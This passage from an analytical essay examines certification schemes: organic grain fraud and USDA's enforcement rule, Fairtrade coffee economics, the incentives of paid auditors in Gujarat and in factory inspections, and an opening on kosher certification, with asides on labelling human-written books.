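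Finally, a competitor noticed that Constant was flooding the market with supposedly organic grain at prices too low for it to be organic. His tip started an investigation, and in June 2017 agents seized records from Constant's house showing that he had never had enough organic land to grow what he sold. *Successful Farming* magazine named him one of ten farmers to watch that same month. The competitor had in effect done the calculation that the inspectors hadn't, using his knowledge of the market instead of Constant's books.

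Constant pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2018. The following August a judge sentenced him to 122 months in prison, and he agreed to forfeit $128 million. The Nebraska farmers each had to forfeit $1 million. Mike Potter received 24 months, James Brennan 20, and Tom Brennan, a decorated Vietnam veteran, three. Burton received 22 months and had to forfeit over $1 million and pay a $100,000 fine. Constant killed himself three days after his sentencing. He had lost many millions on a fish farm and spent hundreds of thousands more in Las Vegas, so almost nothing was left for the government or his creditors to collect.

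A lawyer for one of the farmers argued that nobody had really lost money, since every business in the chain had resold what it bought. This may be true of the feed mills, but shoppers paid an organic price for ordinary meat, and honest growers had to compete with a man who spent nothing on organic methods for most of his grain. This is Akerlof's lemons problem, except that the conventional grain carried an organic certificate.

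A Minnesota farmer ran a very similar scheme from 2013 to 2021, buying ordinary corn and soybeans and reselling them as organic. The sentences did not deter him, and he continued for about two years after the judge sent Constant to prison. Penn State Extension's *Protecting Organic Crop Integrity* puts his sales at more than $46 million and his profit at more than $19 million.

### Can a laboratory recognize organic grain?

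In November 2021 *The New Yorker* published Ian Parker's long account of the fraud, in which he wrote that nobody could confirm that a farmer had grown a crop organically. The Organic Trade Association, the industry's main lobbying group, objected in *Just the Facts, Please*. It replied that certification does confirm this, through yearly inspections, surprise visits and laboratory tests on samples from at least 5% of operations each year. It accused Parker of treating Constant as typical when he was an exception. It also rejected the suggestion that inspectors are beholden to the farmers they inspect, arguing that a careless certifier would lose its reputation and then its business.

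The argument about reputation looks weak here. QAI certified 1,536 operations in early 2017 and 1,729 in 2020, an increase of about an eighth, even as the industry was learning that Constant had held a QAI certificate.

On testing, Parker and the association were partly talking about different things. The association meant the whole system of inspection, which can find a good deal of evidence about how a farmer works. But a laboratory cannot confirm that a sack of corn is organic, and the association admits that no single test for this exists.

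Laboratories can sometimes show that grain is not organic. They can reliably detect genetic modification, as Constant's case showed. They can also detect pesticides, but only if the inspector takes a sample before the residue washes away. When the residue of a prohibited pesticide reaches 5% of the legal limit for ordinary food, the farmer can't sell the crop as organic. The threshold allows for some accidental contamination, such as spray drifting from a neighbor's field.

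A test that finds no pesticide residue proves much less. Organic grain will pass, but so will conventional grain whose spray has washed off, and no simple test of the grain can show how the farmer treated the soil. The evidence gets weaker further along the supply chain. A defense lawyer in the Constant case asked how anyone could tell from a cow or a chicken whether its feed had been organic, and nobody seems to have had an answer.

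The association conceded that Parker had raised one valid concern, whether organic sales were consistent with organic acreage. USDA had started checking this abroad three years earlier.

### Counting harvests around the Black Sea

Before Constant's exposure, people in the American organic trade worried mostly about imports, which supplied about 40% of the country's organic corn and 70% of its organic soybeans, according to the Cornucopia Institute's *Potential, Failures, and Pitfalls of the National Organic Program* (2019). In 2017 investigators found three shipments of corn and soybeans from the Black Sea region passed off as organic, each of 36 to 46 million pounds. The producers had no organic certification, and the grain had first sold at ordinary prices. By the time anyone discovered the fraud, about 21 million pounds of one shipment had gone out, mostly to organic farmers as animal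 feed.

The American system relied on complaints, so it was slow to detect the fraud. Diane Bowen of IFOAM, an international organic association, told Oregon Tilth that European authorities were more active, approving certificates at the border and testing for residues.

In 2018, USDA began comparing the yields reported by farms in the Black Sea region with the yields it would expect. The check requires only a farm's area and a normal yield for the crop. If wheat in a district yields about 3 metric tons per hectare, for example, a 500-hectare farm can grow about 1,500 tons. If it has sold 6,000 tons as its own organic wheat, the other 4,500 tons came from somewhere else. USDA also studied the companies in the supply chain and investigated suspicious shipments.

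USDA (2023) reports in the text of its new organic rule that at least 180 operations, 60% of those in the region, lost their certification as a result. The region's share of US organic grain and oilseed imports by value fell from 49% in 2016 to 21% in 2018. USDA takes these figures as a sign of how much fraud there had been. They are strong evidence that something was wrong, but they don't measure fraud exactly, because an operation can also lose its certificate over bad records. The import comparison also starts two years before the yield checks, so the checks can't account for the whole fall.

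Something similar happened when USDA stopped relying on an Indian government agency to approve certifiers. Indian operations had 18 months to find a certifier that USDA itself had accredited, and by July 2022 their number had fallen 63%, from 4,023 to 1,471. Again, some that dropped out may have been honest businesses that didn't think the American market was worth the trouble. The value of organic imports from India fell by only 39%, so many of the dropouts had probably exported little.

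### The 2023 rule

USDA then rewrote its rules for everyone. Its Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule took effect in March 2023 and gave businesses a year to comply. At the center of it is the mass-balance audit, a check that the amount sold under a label does not exceed the amount that could have been produced or bought under it. Inspectors must now carry one out at every annual inspection. They compare what came in with what went out:

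opening stock + harvest + purchases = sales + own use + losses + closing stock

Suppose a feed mill starts the year with 200 tons of organic corn, buys 1,000 tons and ends with 100 tons. It can have sold at most 1,100 tons. If its sales invoices for organic corn add up to 1,500 tons, at least 400 tons had no organic source. The inspector can run this check on a few risky products instead of everything the mill sells.

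On a farm, this audit compares sales with the harvest in the farmer's records, so a farmer who records a false harvest to match his sales will pass. An inspector can catch this by checking whether the land could have produced that harvest, as USDA did around the Black Sea, but the rule only recommends this yield analysis.

A farmer can also hide sales, as in the example with ten buyers. To catch this, the rule requires inspectors to trace products from each business back to the last certified business that handled them. An inspector at a feed mill may find an invoice that is missing from the farmer's books. Certifiers must also share information and, in cases they consider risky, follow a product through the whole supply chain. This works only if someone compares the invoices from different buyers.

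Tracing used to fail wherever organic grain passed through an uncertified business. In USDA's example, an uncertified trader might buy organic corn destined for chicken feed, store it in an uncertified warehouse, and sell it through an uncertified broker who kept the buyer and seller anonymous to each other. In a South Dakota case involving $71 million of falsely labelled grain and oilseeds, USDA revoked the business's certificates, but the people responsible opened new brokerages, which didn't need certificates. One defendant was sentenced to 51 months in prison. Most brokers, traders and importers of organic products now need certification.

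The rule also requires each certifier to make unannounced inspections of at least 5% of its operations every year, with no more than four hours' notice. Some commenters wanted a higher figure, but USDA refused because most certifiers were already doing 5% and nobody had supplied data to justify more. On their own, these inspections would deter very little, because even if they caught every fraud at the operations visited, the penalty would have to be 20 times the gain. But they supplement the yearly inspections and can catch things that an announced visit can't, such as a farmer with the wrong chemical in his sprayer.

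The rules still don't require a farm's certificate to list its acreage of each crop, an obvious repair that the National Organic Standards Board voted for 15 to 0 in October 2022. In its reply to Parker, the Organic Trade Association had said that the coming rule would do this. Instead, certifiers have to report acreage to a USDA database, and the public can't see it. The association had asked for a similar compromise in its comments to the board, supporting compulsory reporting but wanting the public to see only combined figures, to protect business secrets (Organic Trade Association, 2022). Farmers may have good reasons not to show competitors how much they grow. But the tip that exposed Constant came from a competitor, and competitors who suspect fraud still won't have this information.

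The rule is stricter with imports. Every organic shipment entering the country now needs an import certificate from the exporter's certifier, who must check that the amount listed is organic. All the certificates go into one database, so USDA can add up an exporter's shipments and see whether the total is plausible. The rule does not require a similar certificate for each sale inside the United States, where Constant did his business.

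USDA estimates that the rule will cost an average of $19.3 million a year and bring benefits of $32.9 million if future costs and benefits are discounted by 3% a year. At 7%, the figures are $14.4 million and $24.3 million. Americans bought more than $63 billion of organic products in 2021, so the higher cost estimate is about three cents per $100 of sales. I trust the cost estimates more than the benefit estimates because nobody can count the frauds that the old system missed.

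### Enforcement since the rule

The cost is not shared evenly. Certifiers have raised their fees to pay for training and longer inspections, and farmers complain about the hours they spend on paperwork, according to The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Organic farmers, certifiers express concerns about USDA Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule* (2025). Max Sano of the campaign group Beyond Pesticides argues that farmers should not have to bear these costs and that federal farm programs should support organic growing as a public good.

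Certifiers have not always done the work that the higher fees pay for. Long before the rule required it, USDA had advised them to make surprise visits to 5% of the operations they certify, but QAI visited only 30 out of 1,717 in 2020 and 49 out of 1,755 in 2021. When USDA's auditors returned in November 2024, they found that QAI was telling some businesses that their next annual inspection would be unannounced and asking them which dates to avoid. QAI dropped the practice and retrained its inspectors in May 2025.

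There are signs of progress at the border. Jennifer Tucker, who runs USDA's organic program, said up to 95% of import certificates were now valid. USDA receives more than 3,500 certificates a week and matches them with customs data, according to a USDA newsletter in The Gilmer Mirror's *Organic Insider* (2026). Between January and June 2026, USDA and customs officers blocked more than 417 metric tons of goods worth over $8.3 million, including soybean meal, flour, mangos, herbs and spices.

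The lightest of the three Black Sea shipments in the 2017 frauds weighed about 39 times as much as that. Large-scale fraudsters may have given up on the American market or found more convincing paperwork. The number of blocked shipments would be low in either case, so it can't show which is true.

A check on Uruguayan beef is more informative. The United States imported $552 million of organic beef from Uruguay in 2025, and USDA sent staff to see whether the country had enough organic cattle to supply it. They visited farms and slaughterhouses and examined the national system that tracks each animal from birth. They found some weaknesses in certifiers' checks but concluded that there were enough cattle to account for the exports. Because USDA also checked the supply of cattle, the low count of violations is some evidence that the beef was organic.

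### Why the surplus shows

Adding up a farmer's sales exposes this kind of fraud because land limits how much he can grow. If he passes off other people's grain as his own, he has to sell more than his fields could produce, and the surplus appears in somebody's invoices. An inspector who totals those invoices doesn't need to catch him buying the grain or detect the fraud in a laboratory. The evidence also gets stronger as the fraud grows, because a good summer could explain sales 10% above the normal harvest but not sales of ten times that harvest.

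The method misses some kinds of fraud. Burton's spraying left little or no surplus to count, because the grain did come from Constant's certified land. Whiteside's false form would have misled an inspector by making the farm look larger and its sales more plausible. Counting catches bought-in grain if the reported acreage is accurate, but inspectors still need surprise visits and residue tests to catch other frauds.

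An author's time limits how much she can write, but much more loosely than land limits how much corn a farmer can grow, since one honest author needs ten years for a book and another finishes several in a year. A cap on certified titles per author could stop a seller who labels hundreds of machine-written novels as human-made, an output as implausible as Constant's. But a cap would not catch an author who has a machine write one novel a year, because she could have written that many herself.

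## Fairtrade coffee and a premium shared by too many sellers

Most certifiers accept any seller who meets the standard, and few cap how much can be sold under the label. Fairtrade coffee is the best-studied example of the effects. *Fair Trade and Free Entry* (de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet, 2015) reports little evidence of improper certification and finds that buyers paid what the rules required, so fraud like Constant's isn't the main problem. Yet the growers studied gained about 2.5 cents a pound, at a time when coffee sold for more than a dollar.

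### A price floor, an extra 20 cents and a fee

Fairtrade began in the Netherlands in 1988, when a church-based group launched a label called Max Havelaar in response to low coffee prices. Similar groups abroad later joined it in an umbrella body, now called Fairtrade International, which sets the rules. Buyers must pay at least a minimum price for coffee bought on Fairtrade terms, plus a fixed sum officially called the "Fairtrade Premium". The growers' cooperative spends this sum on projects its members choose, such as schools or better equipment. I will call it the community payment, to distinguish it from the whole premium that a label earns.

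The Fairtrade minimum price for washed Arabica, which makes up most Fairtrade coffee, rose from $1.80 to $2.00 a pound on 1 December 2026, according to Fairtrade International's *Fairtrade Minimum Price for Coffee* (2026). The community payment stayed at 20 cents a pound, and organic coffee earns another 40 cents.

The minimum price matters only when the market price is below it. If coffee trades at $1.50 a pound, a Fairtrade buyer pays $2.20, so the label adds 70 cents. But in March 2026 one group of mild Arabicas averaged about $3.34, according to the International Coffee Organization's *Coffee Market Report* (2026). At that price the label adds only the 20-cent premium, or 6%.

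FLOCERT, a company based in Bonn, does the inspecting. Fairtrade International set it up as a subsidiary in 2003 to act independently of the people who write the standard. *Fairtrade, Employment and Poverty Reduction in Ethiopia and Uganda* (Cramer, Johnston and colleagues, 2014) reports that Fairtrade International was still its only shareholder in 2014, though with limited legal influence, and that a German accreditation body monitored its independence. FLOCERT describes itself as a social business that aims only to cover its costs. It can fine, suspend or expel the businesses it inspects, but they also pay it. Certification was free for producers until 2004.

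The fees are modest. Under FLOCERT's *Fairtrade Certification Fees* (2026), a coffee cooperative with 200 members and its own processing plant pays €612 to apply and then €2,449 a year. Most traders pay a basic fee of €2,310 or €3,338. If a euro is worth $1.15 and each member grows 2,100 pounds of coffee, about the median for Guatemalan cooperative members in 2006, the cooperative's annual fee comes to about two thirds of a cent per pound. The community payment covers that fee once the cooperative has sold 3 or 4% of its crop on Fairtrade terms. Certification also has other costs. For example, some Costa Rican cooperatives run farm shops and would have to stop selling pesticides that Fairtrade bans.

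### How entry uses up the premium

A certificate lets a cooperative offer its coffee on Fairtrade terms, but nobody has to buy it. By one estimate that de Janvry and colleagues cite, small producers able to meet the standard could grow about seven times as much coffee as Fairtrade buyers bought. The rules don't limit how many of these producers can join. At the time, local certifiers even earned a fixed amount for each certification.

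Suppose, with invented numbers, that buyers want a million pounds of Fairtrade coffee a year and pay 20 cents a pound extra for it, or $200,000 in all. Each cooperative grows 100,000 pounds, and certification costs it $4,000 a year however much it sells. If the certified cooperatives share the sales equally, each one's position depends on how many others have joined:

| Certified cooperatives | Share of crop sold as Fairtrade | Extra revenue for each | Net gain for each |
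|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| 20 | 50% | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| 40 | 25% | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| 50 | 20% | $4,000 | $0 |

The first ten cooperatives do very well, so others join until there is nothing left to gain. By then, fifty cooperatives together spend $200,000 a year on certification, which is the entire premium coffee drinkers paid. Nobody has cheated, and every bag with the label contains coffee bought on Fairtrade terms.

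Raising the community payment to 40 cents would not help for long, because a hundred cooperatives could then join before the gain disappeared. Halving the cost of certification would have the same effect.

De Janvry and colleagues write the net benefit per pound of certified coffee as

*B* = *s* × (*ρ* + max(0, *p_f* − *p*)) − *c*

Here *s* is the share of certified coffee that sells as Fairtrade, *ρ* is the community payment, *p_f* is the minimum price, *p* is the market price and *c* is the cost of certification per pound. The term with "max" is the gap between the minimum price and the market price, or zero when the market price is higher. If anyone can join, *s* should fall until *B* averages zero. In the example, *c* is 4 cents and the label is worth 20 cents, so *s* falls to 20%.

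### Thirteen years of Guatemalan sales

To test this, the researchers used the records of a large association of Guatemalan coffee cooperatives from 1997 to 2009. About 100 cooperatives supplied it each year. The records cover 11,602 deliveries from the cooperatives and 3,764 sales to foreign buyers, all of non-organic coffee. The association had the right to sell everything as Fairtrade, so it sold coffee in the ordinary market only when it could not find a Fairtrade buyer.

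The value of the label was hard to separate from the quality of the beans, since a cooperative might save its best coffee for Fairtrade buyers. But the association often sold part of a delivery as Fairtrade and part as ordinary coffee, so the researchers compared the prices of the two parts when they shipped in the same month. Because the coffee was the same, the difference in price must have come from the label.

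From 2001 to 2003, when the market price had collapsed to about 61 cents, Fairtrade coffee sold for roughly 60 cents more, about twice the market price. But the association never sold more than 28% of its coffee as Fairtrade in any year, and at the worst of the crisis it sold only 13%. Averaged over all the certified coffee, the premium was about 10 cents.

Over the whole period, the label earned an average of 4.4 cents per certified pound. Certification cost about 3 cents a pound from 2004, which reduced the average gain to 2.5 cents. In the last five years, when market prices were mostly above the minimum, the association lost 1.2 cents a pound by taking part. The median grower, who sold about $500 of coffee a year, gained between $20 and $50 a year, depending on how much of the money the cooperative passed on.

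The label also did little to protect growers from price swings, although that is the main purpose of a minimum price. If the association had sold everything as Fairtrade, its average price would have been 135.4 cents, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely prices varied) of 14.3 cents. It actually received an average of 115.0 cents, with a standard deviation of 32.0. Without Fairtrade, the figures would have been 110.7 and 32.4.

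I find the main result convincing, but some tests of the theory are weaker than others. When the minimum price was irrelevant, the association sold about 32% of its coffee as Fairtrade. The researchers note that their equation predicts almost exactly this share from a 3-cent cost and a 10-cent community payment. But the payment was only 5 cents until June 2007, and with a 5-cent payment the equation predicts 60%.

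The share sold as Fairtrade also fell when the label was worth most, which they take as a sign that many growers elsewhere were joining Fairtrade. That probably happened, but importers may also have bought less because Fairtrade coffee cost twice as much as other coffee. The association's organic coffee is better evidence of a glut. It made up less than 4% of output, and all of it sold as Fairtrade.

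### Farm owners gained and coffee pickers did not

Results were somewhat better in Costa Rica, at least for landowners. *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification* (Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn, 2022) followed 329 coffee mills from 1999 to 2014. When the market price was below the Fairtrade minimum, certified mills sold at higher prices and earned more. Certification also made mills less likely to close. But each extra cent Fairtrade offered above the market price raised a certified mill's average price by only 0.11 cents. This implies that the mills sold about 11% of their eligible coffee as Fairtrade, an even smaller share than in Guatemala.

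The researchers then used household surveys from 2001 to 2009 to see where the money went. They compared incomes in districts with more and less certified coffee, allowing for other differences between places and years. Going from no certified coffee to the average level had these effects:

| Group | Share of people working in coffee | Effect on income |
|---|---|---|
| Farm owners and other skilled growers | 33% | up 2.2% |
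| Pickers and other unskilled workers | 61% | none detected |
| Intermediaries, such as transporters and traders | 6% | down 2.6% |

About a tenth of the owners' gain came from the intermediaries, because cooperatives took over work that intermediaries used to do. Since intermediaries earned about 40% more than farm owners, this made incomes within the trade a little more equal. But the intermediaries' children became 7.3 percentage points less likely to attend high school. Neighbors who didn't work in coffee gained nothing measurable, although the community payment often went to schools and scholarships. These are short-run effects, and they leave out anything growers gain from dealing steadily with the same buyer for years.

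The two studies' findings are closer than their summaries make them appear. In Guatemala the gain was worth 0.6 to 1.5% of a household's consumption, and in Costa Rica it was worth 2.2% of a farm owner's income. Both gains were small, and neither went to the pickers.

In a study funded by the British government, Cramer and colleagues at SOAS, University of London, surveyed wage workers, including pickers, in coffee and flower areas of Ethiopia and coffee and tea areas of Uganda, covering areas with and without Fairtrade producers. In Ethiopian coffee, more than 30% of the workers in Fairtrade production earned under 60% of the median wage, compared with less than 5% elsewhere. The Ugandan figures were 17% and 5% for coffee, and 30% and 5% for tea. Workers in the Fairtrade areas also got fewer days of work. In Ugandan coffee, they averaged 68 paid days a year, compared with 91 elsewhere.

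Fairtrade International (2014) replied that the study made unfair comparisons between poor smallholders and large plantations, which can afford housing and clinics. It said that among small Ugandan coffee farms, workers in the Fairtrade area did better on free meals, overtime pay and loans. This is correct but incomplete. Of these workers, 28% got free meals and 7% got overtime pay, compared with 14% and none on other small farms. But fewer of them had clean toilets, and the researchers met workers whose loans had kept them in debt to their employers for years. Fairtrade International also noted that the certified flower farm in the study had left the scheme soon after the fieldwork, and that the "non-certified" one had joined in 2012.

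Farm size doesn't explain the gap in wages. After the researchers allowed for it, along with workers' sex and education, coffee wages were still 20 to 28% lower in the Fairtrade areas. This doesn't prove that Fairtrade lowered wages, as Cramer and colleagues acknowledge, because they compared only a handful of places. They noted that the Fairtrade coffee area in Ethiopia was densely populated and that many people there had very little land, which alone could lower wages. It is safer to conclude that they looked hard for a benefit to hired workers and did not find one, which agrees with the evidence from Costa Rica.

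Even a perfectly enforced label can hurt producers who don't have it. *'Made in Dignity'* (Baland, Duprez and colleagues, 2026) models a market where shoppers choose between an expensive labelled product and a cheap ordinary one. As long as some shoppers buy each product, the two must be equally good deals for them. If the ordinary product gets cheaper, shoppers gain and producers without the label lose, and the reverse happens if it gets more expensive, so the label can't benefit everyone. The model assumes that shoppers enjoy buying the labelled product whatever the label achieves. The conclusion might change if they cared about the results.

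### Whose beds the auditor counts

The Fairtrade standard only weakly protects the people who pick coffee on small farms. Cramer and colleagues found that FLOCERT's published checklist for cooperatives paid little attention to wages on farms assumed to have fewer than 20 workers, yet small farms in their survey areas relied heavily on hired labor. American guidance on advertising the label, quoted by de Janvry and colleagues, says that Fairtrade products "directly support a better life for farmers and farm workers", which would lead a shopper to expect the standard to protect these workers.

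A recent investigation in Colombia found the same gap. In January 2025 reporters visited La Arboleda, a large coffee farm that takes on about 500 people for the harvest. According to Repórter Brasil's *Colombia* (2025), it had 12 dormitories for 60 to 80 workers each, and bathrooms without showers. The owner and the manager confirmed that none of the temporary workers had a formal contract. The Rainforest Alliance, a different scheme from Fairtrade, acknowledged that the farm held its certificate.

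A certificate records only that a farm passed, so a shopper can't know whether the auditor saw the dormitories and accepted them or came after the pickers had left. Auditors often struggle to time their visits because most coffee work is seasonal, according to Verité's *Guidance on Independent Auditing of Coffee Farms* (2024). In August 2021, 20 workers were rescued from conditions analogous to slavery at Fazenda Floresta, a farm in Brazil. Evidence in Repórter Brasil's *Brazil* (2025) indicates that the farm kept its certificate from Starbucks's own sourcing program afterwards, which a badly timed audit can't explain. Starbucks did not comment on the specific case.

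Fairtrade's standard for cooperatives has no housing requirement for seasonal workers, Repórter Brasil reports, so auditors would not necessarily have objected to dormitories like those at La Arboleda on a cooperative member's farm. When Repórter Brasil asked about two certified Colombian cooperatives, Fairtrade replied that the reporters had cited the wrong standard, the one for plantations. It added that a cooperative's certificate covers the members who own the farms and does not recognize the farms individually (Repórter Brasil, *Posicionamentos para reportagens sobre condições de trabalho da colheita de café*, 2025).

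Fairtrade International admitted that it needs to do more for seasonal workers, but said that requiring housing would be difficult because many farmers "sell only a fraction of their crops under Fairtrade terms". A farmer who earns the extra 20 cents on only a tenth of her crop can't afford to build much housing, so the glut of certified coffee also helps to keep the standard weak.

### Chocolate without Fairtrade cocoa

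Fairtrade coffee has to stay separate from other coffee all the way to the shop. For cocoa, sugar, tea and fruit juice, Fairtrade also allows mass-balance sourcing, in which a company may mix certified and ordinary ingredients as long as it sells no more under the label than it bought on Fairtrade terms. A factory that processes 100 tons of Fairtrade cocoa together with 900 tons of ordinary cocoa can put the Fairtrade mark on chocolate containing 100 tons of cocoa. Much of the Fairtrade cocoa may end up in unmarked bars, and a bar with the mark may contain none of it.

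The calculations resemble those in an organic mass-balance audit, but an organic inspector uses them to catch mixing, which the rules here permit. They permit it because separate storage and production lines are expensive, and a factory that had to install them might buy no Fairtrade cocoa at all. Farmers receive the same money whether or not the cocoa is mixed.

The cocoa in a bar with the Fairtrade mark may not come from Fairtrade farms, though a shopper probably supposes that it does. This hardly matters if she wanted a cocoa grower to get a better price, because her money did that. It does matter if she wanted to avoid cocoa picked by a child, because she may have eaten some anyway.

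Human authorship belongs with the second kind of purchase. If a publisher with 60 novels by people and 40 by machines put a human-authorship label on any 60 of the 100, the number of labels would match the number of human-written novels, but the label would be useless to anyone choosing a novel.

Overcrowding could affect books too, though it would hurt authors more than readers. Suppose readers who look for the label spend an extra $200,000 a year on labelled books. With a $10 annual fee per title, authors gain on average until 20,000 titles have joined. If proving authorship costs $100 per title, the limit is 2,000. In both cases, certification eventually uses up the whole $200,000. Novels are less interchangeable than coffee beans, so popular authors would still profit, while many others would pay for a label that sold them no books. Limiting entry would protect authors who already had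 the label, but it would deny the label to others who had also written their own books.

Readers would still learn something true from the label, however many authors used it. But they could misunderstand what it covers, like a shopper who thinks Fairtrade sets standards for the pickers' beds. If a certifier allows some use of AI, an accurate label would mislead readers who take "human" to mean no AI at all.

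## Who pays the auditor: factories in Gujarat and kosher food

Randy Constant paid the company that certified his farms, and Fairtrade cooperatives pay FLOCERT. Most certification works this way, because the seller wants the label and nobody else has offered to pay for the checking. But a seller who chooses his auditor can replace her. If she fails him, she may lose next year's fee, and other sellers may hear that she is strict and hire someone else. She therefore has a reason to be lenient even if nobody bribes her.

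An auditor who leaves problems out of her report to keep a client lowers *d*, the chance that an audit exposes a false claim, just as much as a clumsy auditor who misses them.

### What a certifier gains from honesty

A certifier that cares only about profit may choose to tell buyers very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that under certain conditions a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and that it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade. Suppose products' values are spread evenly from $0 to $10, and buyers assume that unlabelled products are worthless. The certifier gives the label to everyone who pays. A labelled product is then worth $5 on average, so the certifier can charge almost $5. Every seller pays, and buyers learn nothing about quality from the label.

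*Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that sellers have no reason to bribe a certifier like this, since it has no better verdict to give them. The example also depends on buyers assuming the worst about unlabelled goods, which readers don't do with books. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. A rival could attract the sellers of the best products by offering to show how good those products are.

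Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, asked when a certifier would turn down a bribe. In his model, buyers discover a product's true quality after using it, and they never again trust a certifier they have caught lying. Taking a bribe therefore costs the certifier all its future profits. His condition for honesty can be rearranged as

*δ* / (1 − *δ*) × *R* ≥ *λ* × *b*

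Here *R* is the certifier's profit from a year of honest work, *δ* is the value today of a dollar next year, and *b* is the largest bribe a seller would offer. A bribe of one dollar is worth only *λ* dollars to the certifier, because secret payments are costly to arrange.

If a certifier earns $20,000 a year, *δ* is 0.9 and *λ* is a half, its future profits are worth 9 × $20,000 = $180,000, and only a bribe above $360,000 would tempt it. If a rival takes half its clients, a bribe above $180,000 is enough. Strausz concludes that honest certification requires high fees, sometimes higher than a monopolist would otherwise charge, and that price competition tends to leave a single certifier. So competition, which helps buyers in Lizzeri's model, can make certifiers easier to corrupt in Strausz's.

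The condition is much harder to meet for a credence good. If only one false certificate in 50 is discovered, the expected loss from issuing one falls from $180,000 to $3,600 for the certifier in the example, and a $7,500 bribe is worth taking.

### Pollution audits for sale

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its most polluting plants to submit yearly audits since 1996. Normally, the plant hires an audit firm, which visits three times a year, samples the air and water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The rules are strict on paper. An audit team may audit at most 15 plants a year, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify a firm for filing inaccurate reports.

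Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers the audits were unreliable. The prices support this. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time, but plants paid an average of about 24,000, and some reports sold for as little as 10,000. At that price, an auditor could hardly have taken all the samples and paid a laboratory to analyze them.

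The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They included all 473 plants subject to these private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. A lottery assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate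 quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the old system, where auditors had no warning that anyone might check. For dust and soot from boilers, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the repeat checks found that 59% were over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, at 75 to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Auditors seem to have written down numbers that would pass without looking too good. They did this even for some very clean plants, perhaps because inventing a reading was cheaper than taking one.

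Across all the pollutants, the two systems compared as follows:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Excess reports of compliance, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |

The new system thus removed about four fifths of the false reports of compliance without replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant in the new system than at a plant in the old one.

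### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30, and there was no clear change in air pollution.

The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because an honest report changed a plant's behavior only if the regulator was likely to act on it. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases. For a plant less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases.

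The size of the average reduction is less certain than the change in reporting, because it depends partly on a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. The researchers give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine, such as those plants' long records of violations.

Nobody knows how much each part of the new system contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together. The fourth part, pay for accuracy, came later and may have had an effect of its own. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. But the bonus began at the same time for every plant in the new system, so something else could have caused the jump.

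Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor could pocket higher pay if nobody checked her work. Repeat checks would do less if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. Random assignment would help little if the fee didn't cover the laboratory bill. This reasoning is plausible, and a certifier that copied only the cheapest part should not expect the same results.

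The whole reform cost roughly $1,300 per plant, including some of the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and the researchers put the benefits at $7,300. They call these figures "far from definitive". The trial lasted only two years, and with more time auditors might have learned to collude with the colleges checking them.

### Factory inspections for foreign brands

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed 16,795 such audits by one large auditing company at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for violations such as child labor, unpaid wages and locked fire exits, and found an average of 6.5 per audit. The researchers compared audits of the same factory with each other, so lasting differences between factories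 could not distort the results.

When the factory or its agent paid for the audit, auditors reported 0.6 (8%) fewer violations than when the brand paid. They reported 4% fewer when someone on the team had inspected the factory before. Familiarity can make an auditor friendlier to the managers, or lead her to check only what she checked last time. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses found about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. A graduate degree made no detectable difference. Surprise visits turned up 0.2 more violations than announced ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

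This evidence is weaker than Gujarat's. Nobody went back to the factories to see what the auditors had missed, so the researchers had to treat a longer list of violations as a sign of a better audit. Who paid also wasn't decided by lottery. Managers told the researchers that brands usually decided who paid, for reasons unrelated to the number of violations, and that the auditing company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability. That makes the comparison fairer, but some hidden difference could remain.

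The effect of payment looks small compared with the change in Gujarat. The two studies measured different things, but the difference may be partly because brands nearly always decided which factories to audit, whereas the plants in Gujarat could shop around for a lenient auditor. If so, a seller's power to choose the auditor does more harm than the fee.

### Kosher certifiers and their rivals

In the American kosher food industry, food companies choose and pay their own certifiers, yet the system has a good reputation. Kosher food follows Jewish dietary law, which forbids pork and the mixing of meat with milk, and requires that a trained slaughterer kill animals for meat. Shoppers can't tell by looking at a piece of beef whether the slaughter met this requirement.

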